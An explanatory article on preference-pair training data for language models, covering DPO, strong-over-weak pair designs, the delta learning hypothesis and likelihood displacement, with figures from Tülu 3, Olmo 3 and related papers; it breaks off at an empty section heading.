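# Preference data that favours a stronger model's answers over a weaker model's: how it works and what can go wrong

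## How strong-over-weak preference pairs are made and used

Preference data is training material for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each item, a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on many thousands of these pairs shifts a model towards text like the chosen answers and away from text like the rejected ones. Originally, people read both answers and set the labels. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used other language models to do this. In the cheapest arrangement, a more capable model writes one answer, a less capable model writes the other, and the first is labelled "chosen" because of which model wrote it, without anyone reading either answer. A strong-over-weak pair is one whose chosen answer comes from the more capable of the two models.

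### From imitation to comparison

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue a passage but may not be much use at answering questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. SFT needs somebody who can write good answers, and it gives the model no examples of worse ones.

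Comparisons avoid both limits. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert gives the basic intuition that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He adds that the chosen answer is often not right, only better than the alternative, and a model can learn from a well-labelled pair in which both answers are wrong.

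The classic way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides into three phases. The first phase is SFT. In the second, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, human labellers pick the one they prefer, and the developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. They fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons in which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% for an answer that scores 2 higher than the other. In the third phase, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise its average score. A penalty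 keeps the language model close to the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data.

Human labels make all this slow and expensive. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing around half a million dollars and running for six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches and a good part of the early batches ending up in the bin. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team that discovers halfway through a project that it needs different labels can't simply order them later. The price per label is just as lopsided. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the same book, puts one human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, against less than a cent for a label from a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. (He also warns that the errors in AI labels tend to be systematic,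 where human errors are mostly noise.)

### The DPO loss

Most of the recipes below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts from the goal of the third phase of RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. That goal has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Rafailov and colleagues turn this relation round, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model:

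$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(d(x,y)+\log Z(x)\big),\qquad d(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $d$ is the log-ratio, the logarithm of how many times as likely the model is as the starting model to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for each pair:

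$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d_c-\beta\,d_r\big)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer, calculated with the student's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi$.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, the model in training, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Its parameters $\theta$ are what training changes.
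- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the student as it stood after SFT.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training ties the student to the reference.

Before the first training step, the student and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training, the log-ratio for one pair's chosen answer is +2 and the log-ratio for its rejected answer is −3. The student is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the two terms are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, which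 gives a loss of −log 0.62, or about 0.47. With $\beta=1$, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01, so further training on this pair would barely change the student, which is why a large $\beta$ keeps the student near the reference.

The size of each update depends on how wrong the current ordering is. In the example, the pair's weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. If the student had ranked the two answers in the wrong order by the same margin, the weight would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

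The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −3 for the chosen answer and −8 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss, although the student has become less likely to write the chosen answer than it was before training. The formula also has no term for quality, so the student can lower the loss by learning any difference between the chosen and rejected answers, whether that is correctness or heavier use of bullet points.

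Many later recipes divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, to reduce the bias towards long answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used this length-normalised version with $\beta=5$. If the chosen answer above had 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the terms would become 0.05 and −0.15, the margin 0.2 and the loss about 0.60. In the developers' early trials on one public dataset, the normalised loss was the only variant to beat the SFT starting point. Its best average score was 57.3, compared with 55.7 for the starting point and 55.2 for ordinary DPO.

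### On-policy and off-policy answers

Answers the student wrote are on-policy data, and answers from any other model are off-policy. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means output from the latest version of the model. Lambert notes that people use the term more loosely for preference data, to mean answers from the current family of models, such as the SFT checkpoint.

DPO in its original form was on-policy in this looser sense, since the SFT model wrote both answers. The DPO paper already noted that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose answers come from elsewhere. The student may give such answers a very low probability before training, in which case training on them provides less information about the text it does write. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, the paper recommends first training the reference model to imitate the chosen answers.

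A strong-over-weak pair always contains at least one off-policy answer, because its answers come from two different models and the student can be only one of them. The Tülu developers compared a fully off-policy dataset with versions in which the student had written one of the two answers, and the latter gave better average scores. In their final mix, however, most of the pairs built on prompts reused from SFT contain no answer from the student (96,911, compared with 19,444 that do).

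### Three designs that look alike

People describe quite different datasets as "stronger model preferred over weaker". *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of which models write the answers from the choice of what decides the label, which such descriptions conflate. In practice, most people use one of three combinations of these choices.

In a judge-ranked pool, several models answer each prompt and a judge, usually a strong language model, scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer. Stronger models win more often, so the pairs are strong-over-weak on average, but a weaker model can beat a stronger one on a given prompt.

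In the teacher-over-student design, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the chosen answer and a weaker model (the student) writes the rejected one. The label depends only on which model wrote the answer. Wang and colleagues test this design with GPT-4o and with larger open models as teachers.

In the third design, two models other than the student each answer the prompt, and the larger model's answer is labelled as chosen. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs this way, using model size as a stand-in for quality. The "strong" model only has to be stronger than the other model in the pair, so it may be no better than the student.

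For example, a user might ask, "My train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the trip?" The correct answer is 2 hours 25 minutes.

| Design | Answers | What sets the label | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-ranked pool | Four models write: 2 h 25 min with the working shown; 2 h 25 min; "about two and a half hours"; 3 h 25 min | A judge reads all four and scores them 4.8, 4.5, 3.0 and 1.3 | Chosen: the answer with working. Rejected: one of the other three, drawn at random |
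| Teacher over student | Teacher: 2 h 25 min with the working shown. Student: 2 h 25 min | Authorship | Chosen: the teacher's answer. Rejected: the student's correct answer |
| Two outside models | Larger model: 2 h 25 min with the working shown. Smaller model: 3 h 25 min | Authorship | Chosen: the larger model's answer. Rejected: the smaller model's wrong answer |

In the teacher-over-student row, the student's answer is correct, but training still lowers its probability. The pair can teach only that showing the working is better than giving a bare result, or that the teacher's wording is better than the student's. In the last row, the label happens to agree with the arithmetic. If the larger model had made a mistake and the smaller one had not, the label would have been the same and the pair would have favoured the wrong answer. A judge can also make mistakes, but its label at least depends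 on the content of the answers.

Teacher-over-student data is also specific to one student, so a developer who changes the student has to generate the rejected answers again. Developers can train any number of students on pairs from two outside models, which makes those pairs convenient to publish and reuse.

### The recipes up to 2024

The practice grew in steps, starting with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022 and Lambert calls the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. In its first half, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the revised answers are used for fine-tuning. In the second half, a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled A and B, and picks the better answer. In early versions, the developers could read the preference from the relative probability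 of the tokens "A" and "B". Constitutional AI contributed AI feedback, meaning preference labels from a model instead of a person, but its pairs were not strong-over-weak because it did not favour any answer based on which model wrote it.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) brought the judge-ranked pool to open research with *UltraFeedback*. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one. The four were drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to open models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, they gave GPT-4 a written standard for each grade, showed it all four answers at once and asked for a reason with each score. They also included several sizes of model from the same series in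 the pool, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

The dataset became the basis of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. They picked the rejected answer at random, rather than always taking the worst, to add variety and make the DPO task harder. With $\beta=0.1$ and no human annotation, the model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and which Meta had trained on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. The comparison somewhat favours Zephyr, since GPT-4 graded the benchmark and had also scored the training pairs. Zephyr remained well behind the proprietary models on mathematics and coding, and its developers did not consider safety. In an ablation without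 SFT first, the model learned nothing useful from the pairs.

Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, from the same period, did not use a judge. According to Wang and colleagues, its chosen answers come from GPT-4 and its rejected answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. For any student other than that Llama model, this is the design with two outside models, one much stronger than the other. The dataset is small, with 12,859 pairs according to a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-curation tools.

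By late 2024 Tülu 3 had become the reference recipe for open models. It kept the outline of UltraFeedback's method. For each prompt, four models drawn from an updated pool wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated them on the same four aspects. The answer with the highest mean rating was chosen, and a random lower-rated one was rejected. The version for the 8-billion-parameter student used 271,409 pairs. Changing the judge made little difference, with average scores between 56.6 and 57.3 across five candidates. Enlarging UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts gave no average gain, but adding new prompts did help.

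Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o annotation for this recipe at about 10,000 dollars. That is a little under a cent per answer, given four answers for each of about 271,000 prompts, and is in line with Lambert's figure. Human labels at one dollar a pair would have cost more than 270,000 dollars. That is a modest sum for a company, but a university group could afford only the GPT-4o annotation.

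Geng and colleagues then tested how much of the Tülu recipe was necessary. They kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter student but dropped the judge and every large model. The chosen answers came from Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. The student matched Tülu 3 on average over 11 benchmarks, which suggests that the gap in quality between the two answers can matter more than how good either one is.

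### Olmo 3

The fullest public account of strong-over-weak pairs in a complete model is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI. It describes a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute released the data from every stage. The family includes Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, then preference training, then a final stage of reinforcement learning.

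For Think, the developers found that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, one of the few open models that expose their reasoning, made the student worse. The same traces became useful again as the chosen answers in preference pairs, provided the rejected answers were bad enough. They could hardly use a judge-ranked pool in the Tülu style, because there were too few open reasoning models to fill one.

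1. Collect 200,000 prompts. The largest source is WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, with 40,701. UltraFeedback supplies 32,778, and the rest cover mathematics, code, science, safety and other languages.
2. Generate the chosen answer to each prompt with Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer with Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about one fiftieth of the parameters, both in reasoning mode.
3. Filter the chosen answers by topic and for traces of another model's identity. Leave the rejected answers alone, on the reasoning that a faulty one may sharpen the contrast.
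4. Remove prompts that overlap with the evaluation benchmarks.
5. Run DPO for a single pass over the data, trying several learning rates and dataset sizes.

The last step is to tune the amount of data. On some benchmarks, scores rose up to roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then flattened or fell, while on a competition mathematics test they were still rising at that point. No step checks whether the 32-billion-parameter model's answer to a given prompt is better than the small model's. The recipe relies on the larger model usually giving the better answer, which it will at fifty times the size.

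Instruct uses 259,922 prompts and a more mixed set of pairs. One part of the data follows the Think recipe with reasoning mode switched off. For a second part, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The developers first updated only the judge and the generators (the models that write the answers) in the older pipeline, and saw no improvement. They attribute this to the generators all being so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. So they always included weak models, and rejected the worst-scored answer instead of a random one. A third part covers multi-turn conversations, with 10,000 prompts, in which the two versions differ only in the final reply. Either GPT-4o wrote the chosen reply and GPT-3.5 the rejected one, or the two Qwen3 models did. In the chat and multi-turn data, the developers also dropped pairs whose answers differed too much in length.

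Ettinger and colleagues tested each source of preference data separately on a 7-billion-parameter development model that averaged 51.9 over nine benchmarks after SFT. Training on data from the previous Olmo generation raised the average to 55.5, and data from the modernised judge pipeline raised it to 55.4. Adding weak generators to that pipeline raised the average to 56.3, and rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Training on pairs labelled by authorship alone, without a judge, gave 57.6, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4.

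The developers cite that last jump as evidence that the two signals complement each other. About two thirds of the gain over authorship-labelled pairs comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Most of the rest comes from instruction-following and chat. On the other six benchmarks, the model trained on the combined data scores within about one point, above or below, of the model trained on authorship-labelled pairs. The comparison covers only one development model.

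The preference stage produced much of the improvement in the finished models. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 65.1 on the MATH benchmark after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning.

### Who uses such pairs in 2026

DPO is no longer the newest method, but it is still used. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*: it costs less than training that needs new answers from the student throughout, it works in domains where no program can check the answer, and it prepares a model better than SFT alone for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Lambert lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 among the open models that use it. NVIDIA's Nemotron models instead use reinforcement learning on a mixture of human preferences and model feedback. Little is publicly known about the leading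 closed laboratories' methods, including their balance of human and AI labels, but Lambert reports that they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (July 2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs, with $\beta=0.1$ and a single pass over the data. For writing tasks, the developers scored sampled answers with their own reward model. For safety, they considered using human-written refusals as the chosen answers, but instead used refusals that the SFT model wrote when instructed to refuse, which makes the chosen answers on-policy.

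Stronger models are now also used as teachers in on-policy distillation. The student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its own probability for each token, which gives the student a correction at every step. Lambert lists Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models that use some form of this technique. It requires access to the teacher's token probabilities and often a shared token vocabulary, whereas a preference pair requires only two pieces of text.

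That low requirement keeps pairs from two outside models attractive, but it is also the subject of the current dispute. Curci and colleagues regenerated the answers in an existing judge-ranked dataset using single pairs of models and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Student models generally learned less from the new data than from the original. They attribute this to writing habits that reveal which model produced an answer.

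## What a model learns from the gap in quality

The argument for using pairs from two outside models is the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under this hypothesis, the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, not better than what the student would write. The student learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers (the delta), and may end up better than either of the models that wrote them. If the hypothesis is right, a developer without access to a strong model can still improve a good student.

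Geng and colleagues state their claim using a utility function, meaning any measure of how good an answer is. They propose that some natural preference pairs meet two conditions. First, the chosen answer is no better than what the student can already produce, so SFT on it hurts the student or at best does nothing. Second, preference training on the pair still raises the student above the chosen answer's level. The claim is only that such pairs exist, and it includes no way to recognise them in advance.

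### Imitation against comparison

UltraFeedback contains answers from models of very different strength. Geng and colleagues made a weak version of it by removing every answer from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, once by SFT on the chosen answers and once by DPO on the pairs.

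Leaderboard ratings are averages, so some of the remaining answers may still have been better than the student's own. A second experiment ruled this out by using the student's own answers as the chosen ones. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 50,000 prompts, and answers from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B served as the rejected ones.

The table shows these results alongside the same comparison for Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues made with reasoning traces. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks for the Llama models and ten for Olmo.

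| Student | Chosen over rejected | Before | After SFT on chosen answers | After DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own answers over Llama 3.2 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (development version) | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT lowered the score in every row, and DPO raised it. For the Llama models, though, the gains from DPO are small, and most of the difference between the last two columns comes from the drop under SFT. A gain of 0.4 points would mean little on its own, so Geng and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with the labels swapped to favour the smaller model's answers. Its score fell to 63.2. The direction of the label mattered, which suggests that the gain was not simply a side effect of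 running DPO.

The Olmo result shows that a student can stop benefiting from imitation even when the model it imitates is stronger. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the stronger model's traces were worse than the ones the student had already seen in SFT. The experiment does not test whether weak chosen answers are good enough, because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the student. The gains from DPO were uneven. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Reinforcement learning recovered that loss. In a single run, it reached an average of 74.1 when it started from the DPO model, compared with 71.9 when it started from the SFT model.

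### From three headings to eighty-one

Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on a feature they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They built sets of answers with fixed numbers of headings and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them in different ways. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
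| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

If more headings count as better, this result clearly confirms that a model can learn from the gap in quality, because both answers in the pair had fewer headings than the student's average and the student still learned to write more of them. The result is also a warning, because the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, and someone who prefers three headings to two presumably doesn't want 81. SFT on the nine-heading answers also overshot, but by much less.

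A result in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain the overshoot. They derive the model that makes the DPO loss as small as possible:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the distribution of the chosen answers, $\pi_r$ is the distribution of the rejected answers, and the other symbols are as in the DPO loss. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer that is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The formula does not stop the process at three headings. In practice, training ends well before this minimum, which is one reason the number of training steps matters so much in DPO.

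When the pairs come from two outside models, $\pi_c$ is the larger model and $\pi_r$ the smaller one. The larger model's quality then affects training only through the ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$, which restates the delta learning hypothesis. But the ratio reflects every difference between the two models, including unwanted ones.

### Tülu 3 without the strong models

The largest test trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with the simplified Tülu 3 recipe, which favours Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. This raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same model on the original Tülu 3 preference data raised its average to 63.0, although GPT-4o gave the chosen answers in that data a higher mean grade, 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98 for Qwen 2.5 3B's answers.

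Other model pairs also worked, but less well. Preferring Llama 3.2 3B's answers over Llama 3.2 1B's gave an average of 61.1. Preferring Qwen 2.5 1.5B's over the 0.5-billion-parameter version's gave 59.3, a gain of 2.1 points, even though the chosen model averages 11.4 points less than the student. With OLMo 2 7B as the student, the 3B-over-1.5B recipe raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2 7B's own preference dataset.

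Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5, level with the Tülu student, but their scores differ on individual benchmarks. On MATH, Qwen scores 63.1 and the student 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better model. The Llama pair provides better evidence, because Llama 3.2 3B is slightly worse than the student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (75.7 against 76.0), and its answers still raised the student to 81.5. On DROP, a reading test, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 31.5 and the student 61.2. The student scored 62.0 after training, so preferring answers from a model that was weaker on DROP did not lower its score.

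More than a third of the total gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge chat answers. The score on it rose from 12.2 to 36.1. None of the 11 benchmarks measures safety, and the student trained on this pair became easier to jailbreak in separate tests.

When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of the labels based on model size. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. Although GPT-4o would have reversed roughly one label in five, training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, only slightly below the 63.4 from labels based on model size. The difference came largely from AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, and the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Agreement with GPT-4o doesn't prove that a label is correct, but the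 result suggests that the data can contain a fair number of doubtful labels without much harm.

Geng and colleagues also read some of the pairs and found no single way in which the larger model was better. In some pairs, only the larger model answered a mathematics problem correctly. In others, it gave more detail on a question of fact, or worked through the steps of a question with a short answer while the smaller model gave only the result. The rejected answers were longer on average, possibly because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

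### How large the gap has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 possible pairs. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, always marking the larger model's answers as preferred, and trained the Tülu student on it. To measure the gaps in quality, they had GPT-4o grade 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

Students did better when the gap between the two models' mean grades was wider, up to a gap of about 0.55, where the gains levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fits the same curve and, like the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, lies past that point, which would explain why the two gave such similar results. The dataset whose chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than its gap would predict. That was the only chosen model much weaker than the student, so the quality of the chosen answers does matter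 when it is low enough. Once the chosen answers were as good as the student's own, improving them further added little.

By contrast, SFT in the same experiments helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, preference training with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. The student had already gone through SFT on strong answers, so more imitation may have had little to add.

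Training on two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. All three models were much stronger than the student. During training, the student became less likely to write the rejected answers, but also less likely to write the chosen ones.

### Likelihood displacement

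This fall in both probabilities is called likelihood displacement. It can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that training can push the loss towards its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1, the values Cho and colleagues use to plot the loss. All other answers share the remaining 0.5. The table shows two possible results of training the student, with the loss for each at $\beta=0.1$.

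| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Displacement | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The loss is lowest in the last row, although the student has become less likely to write the chosen answer. This happens because logarithms are steep near zero. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 2.3, while raising the chosen answer's probability from 0.4 to 1 would change its logarithm by only 0.9. The probability taken from these two answers goes to answers outside the data, which no judge has compared.

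Geng and colleagues suspect that displacement does the most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then lowers the probability of both good answers. That would explain the two failures with the 72-billion-parameter model. By the same reasoning, a student may lose little by drifting away from two weak answers.

One common remedy adds an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. Cho and colleagues calculate that at usual settings ($\beta=0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the added term), this term pushes towards the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Training then comes close to imitation, which a developer with weak chosen answers has to avoid. Their own method, Bounded DPO, instead replaces the student's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the student's and the reference model's. That mixture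 cannot fall to zero, which limits how far training can reduce the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. In their setting, the inputs are random points, each model is a vector, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one. Accuracy falls from perfect at zero degrees to no better than guessing at 90. Two teachers label each input, and training moves the student towards the stronger teacher's labels and away from the weaker teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction of the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.

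An example in two dimensions shows how this can work. Let the true vector be (1, 0).

- The student is (0.8, 0.6), which makes it about 80% accurate.
- The stronger teacher is (0.6, 0.8), about 70% accurate.
- The weaker teacher is (0.28, 0.96), about 59% accurate.

If the student imitates the stronger teacher, it turns towards (0.6, 0.8), and its accuracy has dropped to 75% by the halfway point. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one gives (0.32, −0.16). Adding this difference to the student instead gives (1.12, 0.44), which is about 88% accurate and better than any of the three models at the start. The second coordinate is pure error in this example. The weaker teacher has more of it than the stronger one, so adding the difference removes some of the student's error.

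Longer training keeps adding the same difference. After 3.75 times the first step, the student reaches (2, 0), where its accuracy is perfect. If training continued indefinitely, the student would turn past the true direction and its accuracy would settle at about 85%.

The method fails if the teachers err in the wrong directions. Suppose that the weaker teacher is (0.28, −0.96) instead, which is just as accurate as before. The difference becomes (0.32, 1.76), and one full step takes the student to (1.12, 2.36), where it is only 64% accurate. The proof excludes such cases with a condition:

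$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle u,v\rangle>0$$

The $\alpha$ terms are the cosines of the angles that the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with the truth. The vector $u$ is the student's error, the part of the student at right angles to the truth, and $v$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The left-hand side is 0.19 in the first example and −0.73 in the second. The first term grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves, so the same gap helps a better student less.

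The assumption is that the difference between the teachers' errors does not align with the student's error strongly enough to outweigh the useful signal. Geng and colleagues show that this nearly always holds if the teachers are random vectors with many dimensions. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

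Language models have far more parameters than that, but they are not random vectors. They learn from overlapping text, so a teacher's mistakes may well resemble the student's. Two particular models also differ in the same habits across prompts. Curci and colleagues found that single pairs lowered one student's average score by 0.14 points, while the original judged data raised it by 4.80, and they blame such habits. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but only an experiment can show whether a given pair of language models satisfies the condition.

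### Chosen quality or the size of the gap

Pan and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and the rejected answer is secondary. They used the same Tülu student. For each prompt, they collected five answers and ranked them with a reward model, so they could vary either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed.

On UltraFeedback prompts, when the best answer was always chosen, changing the rejected answer made little difference, and AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When the worst answer was always rejected, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answer went from second-worst to best. A follow-up experiment used datasets built to separate the effects of the chosen and rejected answers more carefully.

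| What changes | Gain on AlpacaEval 2, in two comparisons |
|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, about the same gap | 8.7 and 7.1 points |
| Wider gap, chosen answers also somewhat better | 4.6 and 3.0 points |
| Wider gap, identical chosen answers | 1.4 and 0.8 points |

The last row is the most informative, because swapping only the rejected answers isolates the effect of the gap. These numbers are strong evidence that the gap is not the only thing that matters.

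They conflict with the delta learning hypothesis less than they seem to, however. The student in the weakest condition learned to prefer the second-worst answer to the worst, and its AlpacaEval 2 score still doubled, from 12.7 to 25.8. Geng and colleagues also found that widening a gap stops helping after a certain point, and the gaps in the last row may already have been past it. (The two groups measured quality on different scales, so this is hard to check.)

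Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues base their main comparison on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average over 11 tests. As the chosen answer improved from second-worst to best, the student's score rose by nearly 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 1.1 points on GSM8K, from 79.3 to 80.4.

The Olmo 3 ablations show a similar split. Upgrading the judge and generators brought no gain on average. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.2 to 47.5, but six of the other eight scores fell. Better answers did make a better chat model, but the loss of contrast seems to have hurt it on most of the other benchmarks. When the developers restored the contrast, 1.1 points of the gain came from rejecting the worst answer instead of a random one, which doesn't change the chosen answers.

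Pan and colleagues also make two theoretical arguments, which depend on which model writes the rejected answers. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the formula for the best possible model reduces to $\pi_c$, so the student can do no better than copy the teacher. They also show that when $\beta$ is small and the student keeps writing new rejected answers during training, DPO is close to SFT on the chosen ones. In their test, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Both arguments fit the teacher-over-student design. When both answers come from outside models, the reference model does not cancel out of the formula, and the limit on the student no longer applies.

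Another theorem in the same work states that DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if it is missing from the data. This can hold only for a model that stores the probability of each answer separately. In a neural network, training on one answer changes the probabilities of many others. The student in the headings experiment learned to write 81 headings without seeing an answer with more than three.

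### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

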